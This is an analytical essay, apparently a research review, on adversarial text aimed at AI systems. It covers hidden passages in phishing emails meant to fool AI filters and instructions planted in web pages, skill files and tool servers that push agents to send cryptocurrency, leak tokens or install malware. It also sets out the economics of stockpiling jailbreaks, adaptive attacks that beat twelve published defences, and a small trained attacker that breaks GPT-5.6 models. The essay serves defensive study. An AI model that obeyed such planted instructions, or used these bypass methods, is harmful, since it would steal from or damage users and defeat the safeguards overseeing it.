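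Other senders hide whole passages from the human reader. Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email-security company Sublime, describe two fraudulent emails with such passages, one from an Adidas newsletter and the other from a romance novel. The hidden text was presumably meant to make an AI filter classify the message as harmless. Bertiger and Wescott call this prompt injection, but the passages contain no instructions, so the technique is closer to the older attacks on text classifiers.

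The visible parts of both emails had design features that Sublime associates with AI-generated messages. If a model did generate those parts, the senders used it for the text meant for people and copied and pasted the text meant for the machine. Sublime's filter caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases that week and said, "We did not see it work." However, a company would have trouble noticing messages that fooled its own filter.

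SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text asking an LLM to classify the email as benign. The article doesn't quote StrongestLayer, the security company that reported the email, on who or what wrote the request.

### Instructions planted for agents

To find out how common planted instructions are, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds copies of two to three billion web pages a month. A program looked for typical phrases, Gemini classified each match by intent, and people checked the results. Most of the matches were harmless, and many came from articles about prompt injection.

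Among the real attempts, Google found many pranks, such as hidden requests for an AI assistant to change its tone. It also found websites with text telling assistants to recommend the site's business over others. One of these promotional texts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool, so a machine may have written the injection. A few sites contained instructions meant to steal data or delete a visitor's files. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

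The number of malicious cases Google found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Its search also missed most social media and any injection that didn't use a familiar phrase. A capable model would be good at avoiding such phrases, so the search was least likely to find attacks written by one.

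Reports from later in 2026 describe attempts with clearer criminal aims. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In August, Underhill (2026) wrote in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

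Attackers also plant instructions in the add-ons that agents use. Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Among the components it flagged as suspicious, 26% of skill files and 22% of MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside tools) contained prompt injection or a similar manipulation. These shares cover only flagged components, so they don't show how many add-ons are dangerous overall. Saban's hand-written injections worked far better in skill files than on web pages, so attackers may have found the more vulnerable place to put them.

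In at least one case, planted instructions reached a customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a file that told coding agents to install malware and pass on login tokens. The security company that found the file says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It also reproduced the attack on both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) put the number of known victims at only a handful.

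### Who wrote the text, and for whom?

Much of the AI-assisted crime in these reports targets people. Google's May report describes attackers who used models to map a company's departments so they could write more convincing emails to its staff, and a pro-Russian campaign that probably cloned a journalist's voice. Models also help attackers find software flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that AI had made attackers more productive in researching victims, deceiving people and developing malware.

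Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported in November 2025 that attackers had begun to use malware that queries an AI model while it runs. One such program prompts Gemini for new ways to disguise its own code, mainly to evade software that compares files with known malware. That software is not an AI system in the sense used here.

The May report also describes two programs used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which hide their purpose among harmless code written by an LLM. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. In CANFAIL, the model left comments explaining that certain blocks of code were unused, so anyone who read them could recognise the disguise.

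The table covers the cases in which someone tried to mislead an automated system.

| Case | Meant to mislead | Written by a model? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing attachment, 2025 | Filters and people | Probably | Blocked |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Malware detection, perhaps analysts | Yes, the decoy code | Not reported |
| Fake invoice, 2025 | AI email scanner | Unknown | Unclear |
| Newsletter and novel passages, 2026 | AI email filter | No, copied | Caught |
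| Business-loan emails, 2026 | Email filters | No sign of it | Over 99% flagged by other checks |
| File in a downloads folder | Coding agents | Unknown | Stopped |

The two cases with good evidence of a model's involvement both concern code. None of the six cases clearly shows what the experiments measured, which was a model repeatedly rewriting ordinary prose until another AI system gets it wrong. However, the cases marked "unknown" could still involve a model. A short planted instruction carries few traces of its author, and an attacker's repeated attempts on a private copy of the target would leave none for a security company to find.

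### What holds misuse back

Refusals stop some people, but anyone refused by one model can try another, as Struppek and colleagues did. Refusals also depend on the model detecting the purpose of a request. According to Google's May report, state-linked groups have posed as security experts when asking Gemini for help, and a request to make a paragraph sound more natural gives a model no reason to refuse.

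Companies that offer models through accounts can watch for abuse and close the abusers' accounts, as Google does. Attackers have responded by pooling accounts from several companies and registering new ones automatically. This makes monitoring harder, but it takes effort and leaves new traces.

Another obstacle is that attackers get little feedback from real targets. Many of the experiments gave the attacker a score after each attempt, which an email filter does not. The lack of a score offers less protection than it seems to, since the agents in the fact-checking study succeeded with only a yes or no. But a filter also checks things that rewriting can't change. The classifiers in the experiments used only the text, while Microsoft's filter caught the 2025 campaign through its links, its file type and the way the emails were addressed.

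Perhaps the most important restraint on using such models is that simpler methods work well enough. Rewriting each of the 2.37 million loan emails separately at 1.5 cents would have cost about $35,500 that day, while inserting an invisible character costs almost nothing. The sender could save most of that money by writing a few hundred versions and reusing them, but would still need a reason to think rewriting worked better.

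Attacks on AI companies' products seem to follow a similar pattern. Google's May report found that attackers had made no breakthrough against the security of frontier models and were instead tampering with the software around them. Google sells a frontier model, so it has an interest in saying this, but the attacks it describes, on widely used code libraries, are well documented and have been familiar for a long time.

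### Open-weight models and the four-month lag

Refusals and account monitoring both depend on the developer controlling access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the developer seeing how they use it. They can also retrain it to stop refusing, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their attacker models. The developer can't take the release back if somebody misuses it.

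In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The estimate uses Epoch's index of general capability, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the lag for any one model is approximate.

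Open-weight models may lag behind closed ones by a different amount in writing adversarial text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, of a six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity skills. In Kurakin's experiments, the best open-weight attackers did worse than Gemini 4 Argon but at least as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash, another closed model.

If attacking ability follows general capability, freely available models will match a closed frontier model's attacking ability about four to seven months later, and people will be able to use them without supervision. A company that builds a product on the best model available and leaves it unchanged would by then face freely available attackers of equal general ability. Based on the median jailbreak curve, such attackers would succeed within 25 attempts about 31% of the time, though that estimate is unreliable. Products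 built on open-weight models are often easier to attack from the start.

The largest models need expensive hardware to run, which further delays ordinary users' access to them. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

However, attackers don't seem to have abandoned closed models. Google reports that both criminals and state-backed groups still go to considerable trouble to get commercial accounts, which suggests that they think a better or more convenient model is worth the risk of a ban. Google can see how people use Gemini much more easily than how they use downloaded models, so its reports probably understate the use of open-weight models.

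### Are attackers holding back?

The small number of known attacks could mean that the danger is small, or, as *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests, that attackers are saving their best methods until models can do more for them. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for defenders to find and fix, so an attacker may prefer to keep it for a more capable model. The essay compares this to governments and others stockpiling undisclosed software flaws.

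It makes the argument precise with a simple model. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so that the chance it still works halves in every period of that length. Suppose also that its value grows by one unit every time the target's capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor falls with time and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

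Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

The essay takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on measurements of how quickly AI systems are becoming able to complete longer tasks. With that value, waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 1.0 times |
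| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 60 months | 82 months | 7.8 times |

The last row uses the typical lifetime of an undisclosed software flaw, about five years according to research the essay cites. Few people would trust an AI forecast seven years ahead, and the essay warns that the value of misuse might grow faster or slower than the model assumes.

An impatient attacker gains much less from waiting. If an attacker values money a year from now at half as much as money today, a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months behaves like one with a half-life of six months. The best wait falls from 13 months to 4.4, and the gain from waiting falls from 90% to 22%. Criminals who might be arrested or overtaken by rivals are probably at least that impatient, while an intelligence service may not be.

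The model also assumes that an attacker can use a jailbreak only once. Someone who can use it quietly today and again next year has less reason to save it. Saving attacks also makes sense only if good ones are scarce. If coding agents can produce new attack methods for about a hundred dollars, losing one matters less. This argument for saving attacks weakens to the extent that results from experiments with such agents carry over to real targets.

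Google offers a simpler explanation for the small number of planted instructions, which is that such attacks weren't worth the effort. They used to be difficult, and the agents they hijacked often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. If so, attackers have no secret stock of methods, but they will invest in them as agents get access to more money and data. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated.

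Both explanations predict more attacks in future. If attackers are holding back, polished methods should appear suddenly after the release of a much more useful target, whereas if they haven't yet bothered, clumsy experiments should come first and slowly improve. The pranks and simple deletion commands on the web, and the later attempts to steal cryptocurrency, look more like clumsy experiments. However, these examples come only from attackers who experiment in public, and a well-funded group with a working method would have no reason to test it publicly.

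## Do defenders gain as much from the same ability?

A developer can use a model that writes good adversarial text to find weaknesses in its own systems and train them to resist. OpenAI's results with GPT-5.6 suggest that this training helps a great deal against attacks like those in the training data. But outside researchers have since broken two of the three GPT-5.6 models fairly often with a small attacker they trained for the purpose. A large developer can probably keep its defenses up to date with current attackers, but a company that keeps an old model in service becomes more vulnerable as attackers improve.

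### Training a model on attacks against it

Adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. An attacker writes texts against the current version of the model.
2. The developer pairs each text with the right response. For a film review this is the true label, and for an agent it is finishing the user's task.
3. The model trains on a mixture of these texts and ordinary ones. Without the ordinary ones, it could learn to treat everything as an attack.
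4. The attacker starts again on the updated model.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool in each round, then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks dropped from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

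The main risk is overfitting, in which the model learns to resist particular attacks without learning what they have in common. If every attack in the training data changes the letter l to the digit 1, a classifier may read "terrib1e" correctly and still fail on "terribel".

An LLM can reduce this risk by supplying many varied attacks, and it helps if the LLM keeps learning as the defender does. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted LLM with fixed weights, the same kind of LLM that could also test its drafts, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the third kind improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests.

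A developer with a robust model also needs a capable attacker to improve it further. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on random strings, the success rate of a much stronger attack against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less from the same training.

### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red, the model it had trained to attack its other models, to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of these attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding.

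| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the scenarios of the 2025 public competition | Less than 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from that competition, run again | Resisted 100%, after one correction |
| One hard class of direct attack | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

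The correction concerned a single attack. The automatic grading had counted it as a success, but the researchers inspected it and found that it had failed.

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A model can look robust just because it refuses more requests or does less. OpenAI tested for both and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.

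These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them with its own attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the percentages are results from OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach, and calls for independent tests.

GPT-5.6 also had the advantage of training last. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but OpenAI describes no further training of GPT-Red against the new model. A real attacker can study a model for months after its release.

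The figure of less than 4% is an average over attempts, so it is a poor measure of how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. But OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards around the model, which would presumably stop some attacks. The perfect score on human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote those texts for older models.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

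*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading it can be to test a defence against attacks that aren't adapted to it. The researchers took twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success near zero, and adapted an attack to each one. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

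| Approach | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Extra wording in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
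| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MetaSecAlign, for example, had reported that fixed attack texts succeeded 2% of the time. The coding agent in *Claudini* later broke a 70-billion-parameter version of it as well. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best.

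Fixed texts make a poor test of a defence because they usually worked on some earlier model, so the defence's designers know about them and may have trained on them. A low success rate then shows that the defence handles known attacks, which is useful but isn't what designers usually claim. Running a standard attack program with a small budget has a similar problem, since nobody has adjusted the program to the defence.

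Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers spend time trying to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try. Even if a thorough test fails to break a defence, that doesn't prove the defence is secure.

They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. People collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69%. This 2025 comparison sets the best result from many people against one program. GPT-Red has since succeeded far more often than people in OpenAI's own test.

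The study doesn't measure the resources the attacks required. Its attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see a filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't. A defence that forces an attacker to make a thousand attempts can still stop a spammer, even if it would fail against a well-funded group. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

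### An outside attack on GPT-5.6

In *Climbing the Hill*, published in September 2026, Yin, Jin and colleagues tested an attacker that acts after the defender. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, to write prompt injections. The model's only feedback during training was whether each attempt had worked.

When the researchers trained the attacker directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra, the two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. Robustness therefore gives some protection against trained attackers as well as untrained ones. But the protection disappeared when the researchers first trained the attacker on less robust models.

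On AgentDyn, a set of 560 test cases with realistic agent tasks, the final attacker reached an ASR@10 of 93.8% against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. It reached only 7.3% against Sol, which it had not trained on.

The next table shows how the result depends on the attacker. The first two rows use cases from AgentDojo, which was not used in training, and the others use cases from AgentDyn. The trained attacker in the first row learned by attacking Luna, and the one in the other rows learned by attacking Terra.

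| Target | Fixed text, one attempt | Untrained Qwen3-4B, ten attempts | Trained Qwen3-4B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 29.9% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 0% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0% | 0.2% | 35.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0% | 0% | 22.0% |

A developer who tested only with the fixed text or the untrained model would have concluded that all five targets were almost perfectly secure.

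These rates are compatible with OpenAI's figure of less than 4%, because the scenarios differ and OpenAI tested at a higher level of reasoning effort and didn't say which of the three models its figure describes. The number of attempts can't explain the whole gap, since even single attempts succeeded 69.6% of the time against Luna and 18.3% against Terra on AgentDyn. Training against the particular target is a likely reason.

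*On Task, Off Track*, another outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol, found that injections meant to steer it towards a wrong result succeeded 13.7% of the time on the first attempt. The evidence so far is that Sol is hard to attack but not immune, and that the cheaper models related to it are much easier to attack.

### Does scale favour attack or defence?

Developers and attackers will both get larger models and more computing power. Howe and colleagues have tried to work out which side benefits more, in the most systematic experiments on the question so far.

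They used ten Pythia models, with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most tests were classification tasks, such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review is positive. Three attack programs each added a string to the end of the text. One chose the string at random, a second used the target's gradients to improve it, and a third built it piece by piece without gradients.

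Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task of picking the longer of two words, size made no clear difference.

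After adversarial training, larger models resisted the attack better than smaller ones when the researchers moved the attack string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. When the string came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably.

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model that has had a given amount of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relation is roughly a straight line, which means that

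attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)^s

The slope s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the defence compute would multiply the compute an attacker needs by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. An attacker who also doubled its compute would more than offset the increase. To make attacks require ten times as much compute, the developer would have to use a hundred times as much for defence.

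But a developer only has to train the model once, while an attacker needs compute for every text. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute per text succeeded 50% of the time. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, as much as attacking ten texts at that strength, cut this to under 10%. For a system that faces millions of texts, that training is worthwhile even if further improvements take more compute.

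Attacks also needed more compute relative to defence as models got larger. Howe and colleagues think defence could gain the advantage in the long run if this trend continues.

Newer models have made some of these results out of date. The failure against strings placed at the beginning suggested that training carries over only to fairly similar attacks, but GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in an area that its robustness training had left out. Kurakin and colleagues also cite recent work in which gradient-based attacks worked less well on larger and newer models. The agent in *Claudini* has since improved programs that carry out such attacks, so they may still be useful to attackers.

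The finding about size is better supported. In *INFUSE*, injections succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. A small model may resist partly because it isn't capable enough to carry out the planted instruction. But the order of the three models is hard to explain if capability alone makes a model robust.

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison of attack and defence compute on frontier models. OpenAI's falling attack success rates are consistent with defence catching up, but they could also mean that OpenAI increased its spending on robustness faster than its attackers improved.

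### What each side has

Developers can use far more computing power than most attackers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 chip to search for jailbreaks that work on many requests. Developers also see information that outsiders don't, such as the probabilities a model assigns to each word, and can attack a model before anyone else has access to it.

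Defenders can also repair the weaknesses they find. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the weakness and tests again. If a developer hosts the model, the repair reaches every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, which users may not install.

An attacker needs to succeed only once. OpenAI reports a 0.05% success rate for GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, a thousand independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. Digital Today reports that the British government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and, in about six hours of red-teaming, found a method that worked on every harmful request the testers had prepared.

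Developers respond by adding layers of defense. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra run with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it answers, and other systems look for suspicious patterns across several conversations. The layers' misses are not independent, because one cleverly worded text can get past several of them. If they were independent, three layers that each missed 10% of attacks would let through only one attack in a thousand. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against combined filters.

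Extra layers of defense can also inconvenience honest users, which attackers don't have to worry about. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can interfere with legitimate work.

Attackers gain an advantage over time if a company doesn't update its system. On the median jailbreak curve, an attacker's odds of success more than triple whenever its ratio of right to wrong answers doubles, so the system's owner would have to cut those odds by the same factor to offset the gain. Good safety training delays the problem, as Panfilov and colleagues conclude from the unusually robust early Llama models, but it doesn't remove it.

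Updating a model may not be enough to protect it either. Meta said it had improved resistance to prompt injection in Muse Spark 1.3. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further against version 1.2, its ASR@10 against that version rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. With no more training, the same attacker reached 73.9% against version 1.3. It had evidently learned to exploit weaknesses that Meta's update didn't remove.

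### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Adversarial training is meant to keep attacks on a model from succeeding. Other defences are designed to limit the damage when an attack does succeed. CaMeL is one such defence for agents. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes it as a layer of rules around the model that controls how data flows through the agent's decisions.

The agent's plan is a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. Before each tool call, the layer checks where the call's data came from and whether the rules allow that use.

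Suppose a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session and email the details to a parent. The plan has two steps, booking and emailing. The defence works the same way however convincing the text planted in the booking tool's reply is. If that text orders the agent to record some blood-pressure readings, nothing happens, because the plan has no such step. If it instead supplies a different email address, the layer can recognise that the address came from the tool's reply and not from the user, and block the message.

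This is an advantage over training. A more capable attacker can write more persuasive text, but the layer's decisions don't depend on how persuasive the text is. Companies can also use the layer with a model they can't retrain. A sandbox, which restricts an agent's general access to files and networks, is less precise. If it allows email at all, a deceived agent can still send private data in an ordinary-looking message.

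But CaMeL has drawbacks. Somebody has to write the rules, and rules strict enough to be safe may stop the agent from doing useful things. Planning in advance also suits some tasks less well than others, since an agent that handles a mailbox may have to read a message before its next step can be planned. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some Python features make it hard to prove beforehand where information can flow.

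The design probably protects less against planted text that changes what the agent reports. If a web page lists a tutor at twice the real price, the agent can report the false price without making any forbidden call. Sol's 13.7% failure rate on injections meant to produce a wrong result suggests that this gap matters.

A simpler safeguard is to ask the user for confirmation before any risky action. In OpenAI's tests of whether its models do this, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions and 0.93 for general cases. Here the model decides when to ask, so an injection that deceives it could also stop it from asking. A company can avoid this by using separate software to require the confirmation.

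### When to test attackers and targets

Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers measure a model's skill as an attacker before they release it. This matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them after release. Developers should remove the model's refusals before testing it, since users can do the same. They should also compare the model with the best freely available attacker, because only an improvement over that attacker adds to the risk.

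Such tests can miss models that become dangerous with further training, as Yin and colleagues' results show. Before training, Qwen3-4B almost never succeeded against their targets, so a release test would have found nothing to worry about. After training, it was a strong attacker. A careful test would therefore include some training, which costs more and leaves the developer with a dangerous model to guard. Developers also seem unlikely to hold back every 4-billion-parameter model because somebody might train it this way. For small models, making the targets more robust looks more practical than restricting the attackers.

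Panfilov and colleagues also recommend testing deployed systems regularly, because each new model can make an existing system less safe. A company could repeat its tests whenever a clearly stronger open-weight model appears. Open-weight models match the best closed ones about four to seven months later, so a yearly test would often be out of date.

A small retest can detect a large change. With 50 test cases before and 50 after, the margin of error on a rise from 9% to 31% is about 15 percentage points, so the company would probably notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, it would need about 770 cases each time. The comparison is valid only if the company keeps the cases, the judge and the number of attempts the same.

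### Publishing or withholding attack tools

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use so that other people can't misuse it. Many academic groups also withhold their attack programs or trained attackers. Kurakin and colleagues consider the concern about misuse legitimate, but report that almost nobody can reproduce the published adaptive attacks when a new frontier model comes out. The only reproducible open-source attacker they found, in the Prompt Siren toolkit, had little success in their test on an older Gemini model, so a new model's resistance to it is little evidence that the model is secure.

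Outsiders have difficulty checking a developer's claims when it withholds its tools. Nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-Red on Sol, or on another company's model for comparison. Nasr and colleagues argue that keeping their results secret would have been more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would have kept releasing defences that only appear to work.

The harm a published tool can do depends on what it breaks. An attack on one research defence that few people use is unlikely to hurt anyone. A trained attacker is riskier if it also works on models it did not encounter in training. Yin and colleagues' attacker worked on six such models. They still published their code, and suggest that developers could use the method to train more robust models.

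Their work also shows that keeping an attacker secret gives defenders only limited time. OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026 without releasing the model or the details of its training. By September, researchers at two universities had turned a model small enough for many people to run into an attacker that often broke two of the models GPT-Red had helped to protect. GPT-Red is probably still the stronger and more versatile attacker, so keeping it private may prevent some harm.

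A developer could also let independent testers use a private attacker under supervision and publish the test cases, the scoring rules and the result for each case. Outsiders could then check the scoring and run their own attackers on the same cases. They still couldn't verify how thoroughly the testers had used the private attacker, so the choice of testers would matter.
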